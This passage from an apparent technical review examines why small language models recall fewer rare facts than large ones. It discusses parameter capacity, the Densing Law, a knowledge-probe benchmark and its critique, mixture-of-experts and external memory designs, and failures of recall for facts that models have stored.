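Huang and colleagues' results are hard to apply to rare facts, mainly because the OLMo tasks involved learning rules. Every example of the comparison task provides evidence about the same hidden ordering, so a model can learn that ordering by combining thousands of different examples. But sentences about other bridges can't teach a model the year a particular footbridge opened.

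The tasks were also much more common than a typical rare fact. Even one example every ten batches adds up to about 5,000 over 50,000 batches, some 500 times as many as for a fact mentioned ten times in 210 billion tokens. The cycle of learning and forgetting could well be worse for such a fact, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

Gu and colleagues' experiments cover part of this gap because their biographies consist of arbitrary facts. The researchers compare a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model should use its capacity wherever it reduces the loss most, so a biography that rarely appears may never be worth storing. This reasoning resembles the utility rule, and it also predicts that a model of a given size won't learn facts that appear below a minimum frequency.

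One experiment tested how rare a fact could be before models of different sizes failed to recall it reliably. The training text included biographies of 10,000 imaginary people, which appeared at very different rates and together made up 1% of the text. For each model size, the threshold was the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted power of 1.28, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

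That effect is much larger than the fall in median citation counts that Smith and colleagues found, although a median is only a rough guide to the rarest works a model can recall. Gu and colleagues tested models on real facts from PopQA and found that the popularity a fact needed for 60% accuracy generally fell as models grew, but at different rates in different model families.

These results are good evidence that facts compete with other text for a small model's parameters. They don't show that the update-and-forget cycle is the cause, because Gu and colleagues didn't track what happened to a fact between its appearances in the training data.

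### Showing rare material more often

If utility depends on frequency, developers could make a rare task more frequent in the training data instead of building a larger model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this might be the more efficient way to teach a model a particular task. In the worked example, doubling the frequency of the rare task raises its feature's utility from 0.02 to 0.04. A model with a width of 4 then keeps that feature but loses the common feature with a utility of 0.03.

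Including an example in every batch is reasonable for one skill or a few thousand facts, but the share of the training text this takes up grows with the number of items. In the OLMo runs, one example of the comparison task per batch took up 4 tokens out of about 4.2 million, or roughly a millionth of the text. Giving a million facts the same frequency, at four tokens each, would use about 95% of the text. Real sentences are longer than four tokens, and there are far more than a million rare facts.

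Plain repetition is also a poor way to raise frequency. *FictionalQA* cites evidence that too much of it can harm a model. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the Wikipedia articles behind a set of obscure questions. Repeating the articles raised the model's score on those questions from 7% to 16%. Having the model write varied study material about the articles, such as paraphrases, questions and links to related facts, and training on that raised the score to 66%.

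Lin and colleagues then tried this on all 6 million Wikipedia articles, probably the best available test of the remedy at scale. They generated a trillion tokens of study material, mixed it with a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and trained the model on the mixture four times, for a total of 8 trillion extra tokens. The model's SimpleQA score rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for Llama with 405 billion parameters.

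On this test, extra exposure to the facts more than made up for a fiftyfold difference in size. The gains were much smaller on Natural Questions, which covers better-known subjects. There the smaller model's score rose from 29.0% to 31.2%, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 41.5%. The smaller model also still answered fewer than a quarter of the SimpleQA questions correctly, after training on study material that averaged about 170,000 tokens per article.

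Adding more articles doesn't always reduce recall of the others, however. When Lin and colleagues added several times as many new articles with ordinary fine-tuning settings, recall of the original ones fell sharply. Recall recovered with larger training steps and much more ordinary text, even though the original material had shrunk from 80% of the mixture to 2.5% and the number of steps on it stayed the same. They don't know why the ordinary text helped, and the result doesn't fit easily with the idea that other text mainly causes forgetting.

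An option that takes fewer resources is to leave some of the facts out of the training data. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on text that included biographies of 1.28 million people, and it learned almost none of them. When they randomly deleted about 44% of the biographies and let the rest appear more often, the model recalled about 40% of the full set. Keeping slightly more, 62.5% instead of 56.25%, brought recall back to near zero. They also tried adding very short versions of each biography, so that each fact appeared more often in the same number of tokens. With real Wikipedia biographies, this increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

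Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, use information theory to reach a similar conclusion. When the training text contains more facts than a model can hold, the model learns fewer than would fit, and fewer still when some facts appear more often than others. They also propose limiting the number of facts. *It's All Training* (2026) cites a result from Ye and colleagues in which a model with 110 million parameters matched one ten times as large at recalling facts about entities.

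Pruning of this kind can make better use of a small model's capacity, but someone has to decide which facts to keep. *It's All Training* reports how models handle subjects left out of the selection. The researchers trained them on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, expanded into many different questions and answers. One, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters active, declined to describe 20% of the subjects it had trained on and 67% of those it had not. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the trained subjects and 62% for the others. OLMoE, which has about as many active parameters but was trained on ordinary web text, declined only 7% of the unselected subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims about them were correct.

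## What can and cannot stand in for parameters

The 8-billion-parameter model trained intensively on Wikipedia beat a model fifty times its size on SimpleQA, but few small models get that kind of training. Their developers usually make general improvements instead, with better designs, cleaner text and longer training. These have made small models much better at mathematics and programming, but so far there is little sign of a similar gain in recalling rare facts.

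### The case that size matters less each year

The main argument that small models are catching up is the Densing Law, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size at which a model from a fixed reference series would get the same test scores. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

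Among 29 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters did about as well as a Mistral model with 7 billion released four months earlier. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in November 2025. It covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model would match one about 11 times its size from a year earlier.

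A small model's poor recall would be a temporary problem if this also held for rare facts, but four of the five tests behind the original estimate cover reasoning, mathematics and programming. Better general methods can raise scores on those four, but they can't supply arbitrary facts. The fifth test, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. It mainly tests knowledge, much of it found in textbooks.

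The rate is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the choice of tests and reference models. The reference models they trained had at most 0.83 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of larger models are extrapolations. The researchers also found that shrinking a large model, by removing parts of it or training a smaller one to imitate it, usually lowered the density.

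### A test built from obscure facts

Li designed the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to measure only knowledge that a model has to store. He released the first version in April 2026 and has since revised it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata (557) and catalogues of computer scientists (345).

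Six "landmark" models, ordered from least to most capable, determine the tiers. A question goes in the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that none could answer. If a weaker landmark answered correctly and a stronger one didn't, Li dropped the question, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

In the revised version, a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, so a score of 50% doesn't mean it can recall half of all rare facts.

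Li tested 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 percentage points. The fitted line, worked out from his size estimates for other models, gives scores of about 24% at 1 billion parameters, 40% at 10 billion, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at 1 trillion. The gain varied widely between tiers.

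| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Model size makes little difference in tier 1 because nearly every model knows those facts. It also makes little difference in tiers 6 and 7 because most of the open models are too small to know the facts in those tiers. Smith and colleagues' formula also gives an almost flat curve for the rarest topics at small sizes. The best closed models answered 22% to 28% of the tier 7 questions correctly, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses and at least nine of the questions were too easy for the tier.

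Li's choice of questions probably accounts for some of the close fit. He kept only questions on which more capable landmarks did better, and five of the six landmarks are open models of increasing size. He checked the fit by predicting each model's size from the rest, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the questions stay the same. Nobody selected SimpleQA's questions using this series of landmarks, and size still accounted for 90% of the variation among the ten open models with published SimpleQA scores. The relation between size and recall therefore seems real, even if the 91% is somewhat too high.

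The leave-one-out check also shows how far individual models can depart from the line. Half of the predicted sizes were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual size, and 86% were within a factor of three. Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored like typical models about four times their size, while several small Qwen models scored like typical models well under half their size. Smith and colleagues also found Llama far ahead of Qwen at 8 billion parameters. A well-made model can therefore match an average one several times larger, but these data show no sign of a small model matching one a hundred times larger.

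### Little or no gain over time

Li tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size by fitting the scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to both size and release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). The Densing Law would predict about 1.29 points a month.

This result doesn't rule out slow progress. The top of the confidence interval is about 4 points a year. In this group of models, a tenfold increase in size added 14.9 points, so a gain of 4 points is equivalent to making a model 1.8 times as large. That would be a useful improvement, but the Densing Law implies a factor of about 11 a year.

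Li made the same calculation for four common tests, using scores that developers had published.

| Test | Content | Open models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's probes | Facts from common to obscure | 93 | 0.09 |
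| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Among models of the same size, scores rose about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond but less than half a point a year on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is weak evidence alone because it comes from only ten models, but it agrees with the probe result. Someone who judged a new small model by its GPQA score could easily overestimate how many obscure facts it can recall.

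More frequent refusals in newer models may hide some of the progress. Li thinks this happened with Anthropic's closed models, where Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. The same could be true of some open models.

The flat trend also reflects what developers have done so far, and a model of a given size may be able to do more. Li attributes the trend to the limit on how many arbitrary facts the parameters can hold, but that limit doesn't explain why models would stay at about the same level if they are well below it. The model that studied Wikipedia tripled its SimpleQA score without gaining parameters, so its original training must have left room for more facts. Ordinary improvements in training don't seem to use that room for obscure facts.

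### Criticism and revision

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran the code for the first version in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found two serious problems. That version subtracted a point for every wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score in a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero.

Setting a floor of zero on scores helped small models most, because they tried to answer many hard questions and got them wrong. Models with under 1 billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion parameters dropped only from 0.57 to 0.51 when it was removed. Without the floor, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to a gain of about 28 points instead of 15.

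The slope matters because Li also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. On a steeper line, the same difference in score corresponds to a smaller difference in size.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, whose names often belonged to more than one computer scientist. The expected answer to another question, about which country Cape Simpson is in, was "Greenland", although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

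Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan take this change as evidence that the method can't reliably estimate the size of closed models, and they don't present the lower figure as GPT-5.5's likely size.

Li then revised the paper, dropping the penalty for wrong answers, which made the floor irrelevant, and removing 89 faulty questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 5.3 trillion to 1.6 trillion.

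He also found that different penalties fitted the open models almost equally well but changed the estimates for closed models by a factor of two to three. A good fit to the open models therefore can't show which scoring rule gives the right sizes for closed ones. Above 1 trillion parameters, the line is also fitted to very few models of known size.

The findings that matter for small models held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan found a similar relation between size and score in every reasonable subset of the open models, including those with under 30 billion parameters. They still found no clear rise over time in scores at a fixed size when they controlled for developer and model family, or left out the open landmarks. They objected only to the claim that this "falsified" the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover recall of rare facts. Their objection seems right, because reasoning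 can improve quickly at a fixed size while factual recall stays the same.

### Which facts models know

Li also used the probes to study which facts models tend to know. For questions from Wikidata, he measured each subject's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. He then compared questions that asked for a name with those that asked for a founding or opening year.

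| Language editions | Questions | Names answered correctly | Years answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Models did better on the names of more prominent subjects, but beyond a certain point they did no better on the years. Li suggests that text about a famous bridge repeats its name constantly but seldom mentions when it opened. If so, recall of a fact would depend on how often text states it, however famous its subject is. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that documents mentioning only one half of a fact did little for recall. The most prominent group has only 39 questions, though, so the apparent fall from 53% to 47% may be due to chance.

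The type of subject mattered too. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 percentage points more often than the journals' prominence would predict. They knew those of towns and other places 31 points less often than predicted. A plausible explanation is that citations and library records repeat details about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of an article. However, Li didn't count how often the training text stated each fact.

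Citation counts only moderately predicted which computer scientists the models recognized. On average, models recognized 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. They recognized at least 86% of researchers who had created very popular software or had their own Wikipedia page, whatever their citation count. Li thinks this is because tutorials, documentation and blog posts repeat those people's names.

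Some apparent exceptions came from bad data. Of four highly cited systems researchers whom models rarely recognized, three had been credited with citations that belonged to other people of the same name. Another researcher, Dan Suciu, had an 18% recognition rate, but a model that gave his field as databases would have been marked wrong. Sturgeon and Chan note that the answer key listed programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases.

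### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters is a better measure of how many facts the model can hold than the number of active parameters, which are those it uses for a given token. Each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Across 41 such models, Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

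Sturgeon and Chan point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a measure that varies so little can't explain much. In their comparison, the typical error in predicting model size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters. They still agree that total parameters matter more. A mixture-of-experts model with about 600 billion parameters scores like a dense model of the same total size, even though only 37 billion of its parameters are active.

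Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mixture of Parrots*. They trained small models on imaginary phone books that paired random five-letter names with eight-digit numbers, then measured the largest phone book each model could recall with over 90% accuracy. The size of that phone book depended on the total number of parameters, even when the router used only 2 of 64 experts for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

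They also give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model of width m must memorize n random items and has K experts. The router can divide the items into K groups, so that each expert has to memorize only about n/K of them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of parameters needed is

active: n/K + K × m

total: n + K × m

The term K × m counts the router's parameters. With 1 million items, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the model needs about 20,000 active parameters but just over 1 million in total. A dense model would also need about 1 million, and would use all of them for every token. Experts therefore reduce the computation needed to recall a fact but not the number of parameters needed to store it.

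To test reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Accuracy depended mostly on active parameters, and adding experts helped little. They also trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones of the same total size on tests of world knowledge but did worse on common-sense questions. Mixture-of-experts models trained on mathematical text also did worse than dense ones of the same total size.

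A mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, should recall facts more like a 13-billion-parameter model than a 1-billion-parameter one. It runs about as fast as the smaller model, but it won't fit on a device with room for only 1 billion parameters. Each new token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in fast memory.

### Storage outside the main model

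If small models miss rare facts because they lack space, adding storage should help even when the rest of the model stays the same size. The usual way to add storage is retrieval, in which a search program finds documents related to a question and places them in the model's input. The model can then take the answer from the text instead of recalling it.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried storing the extra knowledge as parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this twice more, making four levels. They gave the groups their own blocks of parameters, which together form a memory bank. For each question, a program finds the closest group at each level and temporarily adds those groups' blocks to the model. The models in the table use the first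 three levels.

The scores are averages over seven tests that require specific knowledge. As a control, the researchers trained a general-purpose block the same size as the fetched ones and used it for every question.

| Main model | Parameters fetched | Parameters in the bank | No memory | General block | Fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
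| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Judging by the general block, extra training and a slightly larger model accounted for only 1 to 2 points of the gain. The other 4 or so points came from choosing blocks to suit the question. The smallest model also improved from 34.1% to 39.2% when Pouransari and colleagues kept its own parameters fixed and trained only the memory, which is good evidence that extra storage helps by itself.

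However, the bank stores information inefficiently. With a bank of 4.6 billion parameters, the 160-million-parameter model did about as well as an ordinary model with 410 million. In another experiment, increasing the bank from 4.6 to 18.7 billion parameters while barely changing the amount fetched raised the score by only 1 point. Some of the seven tests are largely about common sense, so they may understate the benefit for rare facts.

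The benefit was much larger on a test that asked for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the 20% of elements that appeared least often in the training text, adding memory raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17% to 83%. A lack of room in the original model can't explain this gain. Specifying all 118 atomic numbers takes fewer than 1,000 bits, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got 96.6% of them right without added memory.

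Forgetting during training, as in the update-and-forget cycle that Huang and colleagues described, better explains the atomic number result, and Pouransari and colleagues give a similar explanation. Only text on related subjects changes a given memory block, so the block is less likely to lose what it learns about a rare element. The result is stronger evidence that rare facts need protection from other text than that small models are full.

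### A lookup table for short phrases

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested a different kind of store, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram adds a large table that the model reads from at every token. A fixed formula turns the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers, and the model retrieves a list of numbers from each row. After the words "Alexander the Great", for example, it can retrieve information about that phrase without having to work out that the separate words form a name.

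There are far more possible phrases than rows, so different phrases sometimes share a row. The model uses several separate tables to reduce this problem. It also multiplies the retrieved information by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which is close to 0 when the information doesn't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues trained four models, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token, on the same 262 billion tokens. In the table, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

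| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in lookup table | TriviaQA | PopQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | None | 33.0% | 15.1% | 42.8% |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | None | 48.8% | 19.2% | 50.9% |
| Mixture of experts with Engram | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 50.7% | 19.4% | 55.9% |
| Mixture of experts with larger Engram | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 51.8% | 21.2% | 57.5% |

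The most informative comparison is between the two models with 26.7 billion parameters. Moving 5.7 billion parameters from experts to the lookup table raised the score on BBH by 5 points, but the score on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, by only 0.2. Recall of rare facts seems to have depended mainly on the total number of parameters, and hardly at all on whether they were in experts or the table. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table helps with reasoning because the early layers no longer have to piece together common names and phrases.

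Adding almost 13 billion parameters to the table raised scores by only 2 points on PopQA and 1 on TriviaQA, with no increase in active parameters. Cheng and colleagues think the larger model needed more training to make full use of its table, since its advantage was still growing when training ended.

They also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA at 29%, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

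That conclusion is probably too strong. The model had learned to rely on the table, so removing it could also disrupt access to facts stored elsewhere. For example, if the table helps the model recognize "Alexander the Great", the model may fail without it to retrieve facts about him that are stored in the experts. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model did nearly as well on both factual tests without a table, so experts can hold most of the same facts.

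The table can be kept in a computer's ordinary memory instead of a graphics processor's expensive memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. In one test, a table with 100 billion parameters slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by only 2% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 3%. The test didn't measure recall, so it doesn't show how many more facts a small model would know with such a table.

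### When the lookup fails

If a text search finds nothing, the model recalls rare facts no better than it would from its parameters alone. Finding the wrong page can be worse, because the model may take an answer from it. A search for a little-known bridge might return a page about another bridge of the same name, and the model might give that bridge's opening year. Such mix-ups are especially likely when a rare subject shares its name with something better known.

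Pouransari and colleagues compared their memory bank with a simple retrieval system. These are the scores on the tests of specific knowledge, without worked examples in the input.

| Model | No added knowledge | Retrieval from web text | Retrieval from Wikipedia | Memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32.8% | 32.6% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| 410 million | 38.5% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 46.9% | 46.1% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

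Retrieval from 70 terabytes of web text made every model slightly worse, although the models had trained on the same collection. Pouransari and colleagues blame the low quality of the text. Retrieval from Wikipedia, which takes up only 21 gigabytes, gave better results but still slightly lowered scores on tests of common knowledge, where the models needed it less. The 410-million-parameter model did best with Wikipedia and the memory bank together, at 45.7%.

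These figures probably understate what retrieval can do, because the search method was basic and the models had no post-training to help them use documents. A system with better search and a model trained to evaluate the results should do better, especially on rare facts that have a clear page of their own.

Apple's memory bank always returns something, because the program fetches the closest blocks it can find. When it fetched the wrong blocks, the models still performed, on average, at least about as well as they did without memory. But they can miss a specific fact. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%.

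Engram also returns something for every phrase, even ones that never appeared in training. The gate can reduce the influence of an irrelevant row, but a low gate value doesn't make the model abstain. Both studies report accuracy without separating false answers from abstentions, so it's unclear whether a model that loses access to an element's atomic number would decline to answer or give another element's number.

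## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

Switching off Engram's table may have cut the model off from facts stored elsewhere in its parameters. An intact model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. This is the most serious qualification of the argument from capacity, because a small model may give a wrong answer even though it had room for the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to measure how many failures have this cause.

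### Testing storage and recall separately

The WikiProfile test contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. The researchers gave it to 13 models and collected over 4 million answers. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and had it continue. In a second task, they gave it the same passage followed by a question asking the bassist's name. A model passed a task if more than half of its answers were right, and passing either task counted as encoding the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass all four questions without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two for the band.

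Suppose a model completes the passage correctly in six of eight attempts and usually names Paterson when asked about the band, but names the band in only three of eight attempts when asked about Paterson. The fact then counts as encoded but not known.

The table's figures are percentages of all the facts, except in the last column, which is the third column divided by the second. The encoding tasks did not allow models to reason before answering, because reasoning might have let them work out the answer from other facts.

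| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only after reasoning | Encoded but never recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
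| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |

The smallest Gemma model failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest 23%. In models that encoded more facts, failed recall made up a larger share of the errors. Of the facts that each model could not recall directly, the 1-billion-parameter model had encoded 14% and the 27-billion-parameter model 63%. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of all the facts, but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them.

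The last column suggests that scaling improves both what Gemma models store and their access to it, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that it increases storage without necessarily improving access. Direct recall of encoded facts rose from 6% to 47%, and the number of unrecalled facts grew only because the larger models had encoded so many more. Some of the rise may come from small models guessing an answer from the passage, which would count as encoding and make their recall look worse than it is. However, the larger models' encoded facts probably include more obscure ones, which would lower their recall rate.

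The rules also widen the gap between encoding and knowing, since a model needs one success out of two to count as encoding a fact and four out of four to count as knowing it. GPT-5 passed all four questions for 65% of its encoded facts, but for 83% it passed the two questions that follow the order of the passage. About half of its recall failures would therefore disappear if reversed questions didn't count.

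### Rare and popular facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Ten of the 13 models had a substantially larger gap between rare and popular facts in recall than in encoding. The researchers infer that models now fail on rare facts mainly because they do not recall them.

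That inference doesn't extend to small models. The three exceptions were the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model had a much larger encoding gap than the frontier models, meaning it had failed to store many rare facts, as the argument from capacity predicts.

Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the encoding gap between rare and popular facts may look small only because the model encoded nearly all the facts tested. It failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an 11-fold difference, whereas it failed to recall encoded facts only 2.4 times as often when they were rare. A set of more obscure facts might well reveal a large encoding gap in the biggest models too.

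### Reversed questions

Researchers use the term "reversal curse" for the difficulty with reversed questions, as in the Oasis example. The most common failure was missing a fact in both directions in the smaller models and missing only the reversed questions in larger ones.

Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall, rather than a failure to learn the link between two items in a form that the model can use backwards. They tested this with multiple-choice versions of the same questions, offering Love and Money alongside three other bands, for example. Reversed questions were then no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. If a model had stored no link between Paterson and the band, including the band's name among the options shouldn't help it choose correctly.

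Choosing the right band in a multiple-choice question is good evidence that a model has stored the fact, but weaker evidence that it has a link from Paterson to the band. With the options in the input, the model could use only the link from band to bassist, checking whether Paterson was the bassist of each band listed. Lu and colleagues found that small models needed about as much capacity to learn associations in both directions as to learn two unrelated sets of facts. A model that can name the bassist but not the band may therefore have stored only one direction, so some of these "recall" failures may be partly failures of storage.

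### What reasoning recovers

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this helps models trained to reason recall facts, even though a question such as who played bass in a band requires no calculation. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, and the models may have inferred or guessed some of those answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning improved recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

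In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identified two ways reasoning helps a model recall facts. The first is the extra computation itself. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model scored 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, up from 20.6% without reasoning. The second is that recalling related facts can help the model recall the missing one. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers supplied the facts from that list, leaving out the one that gave the answer.

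Reasoning can also introduce errors. The model's final answers on the same test were right 41.4% of the time when all the checkable facts in its reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

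Small models gain less from reasoning partly because they have fewer stored facts to recover. Even if reasoning had recovered every fact that the smallest model had encoded but could not recall directly, the model would have gained only about 13 points. Small models also recover a smaller share of these facts. The table shows that reasoning recovered about 64% of them for GPT-5, 11% for Gemma with 4 billion parameters and 4% for Gemma with 1 billion. Small models probably also produce more false facts while reasoning, which would make reasoning less useful, although neither study tested this.

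Size doesn't explain the whole difference, because Google had not trained the Gemma 3 models to reason in this way. Calderon and colleagues only prompted them to do so. This made the three larger models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly consistently. Even models trained to reason may not use that ability well for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four such models did better on factual questions when explicitly told to think step by step. Further training can improve this kind of reasoning.

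Gekhman and colleagues report that less capable models benefit more from reasoning, which seems to contradict the Gemma results. But the least capable model they tested has 32 billion parameters, so their study doesn't cover small models. They also measured relative gains, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts for more than one from 50% to 70%. Their measure gave the most weight to whether any of up to 100 attempts was right.

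### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

Researchers can also look for a missing answer in the probabilities a model assigns before it outputs anything. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In their example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the tokens "Saint", "St" and "C", which could each begin one of its names, together had about half of the probability. But the model output "Mos", which begins a competing answer, because its probability of 0.31 was higher than that of any one of the three.

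The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 at this point. They asked 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table covers six of the nine models post-trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
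| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

Between the smallest and largest Llama models, commitment failures nearly doubled, while all other errors fell from 2,158 to 879. This agrees with the Gemma results, in which larger models stored more facts but still failed to recall many of them.

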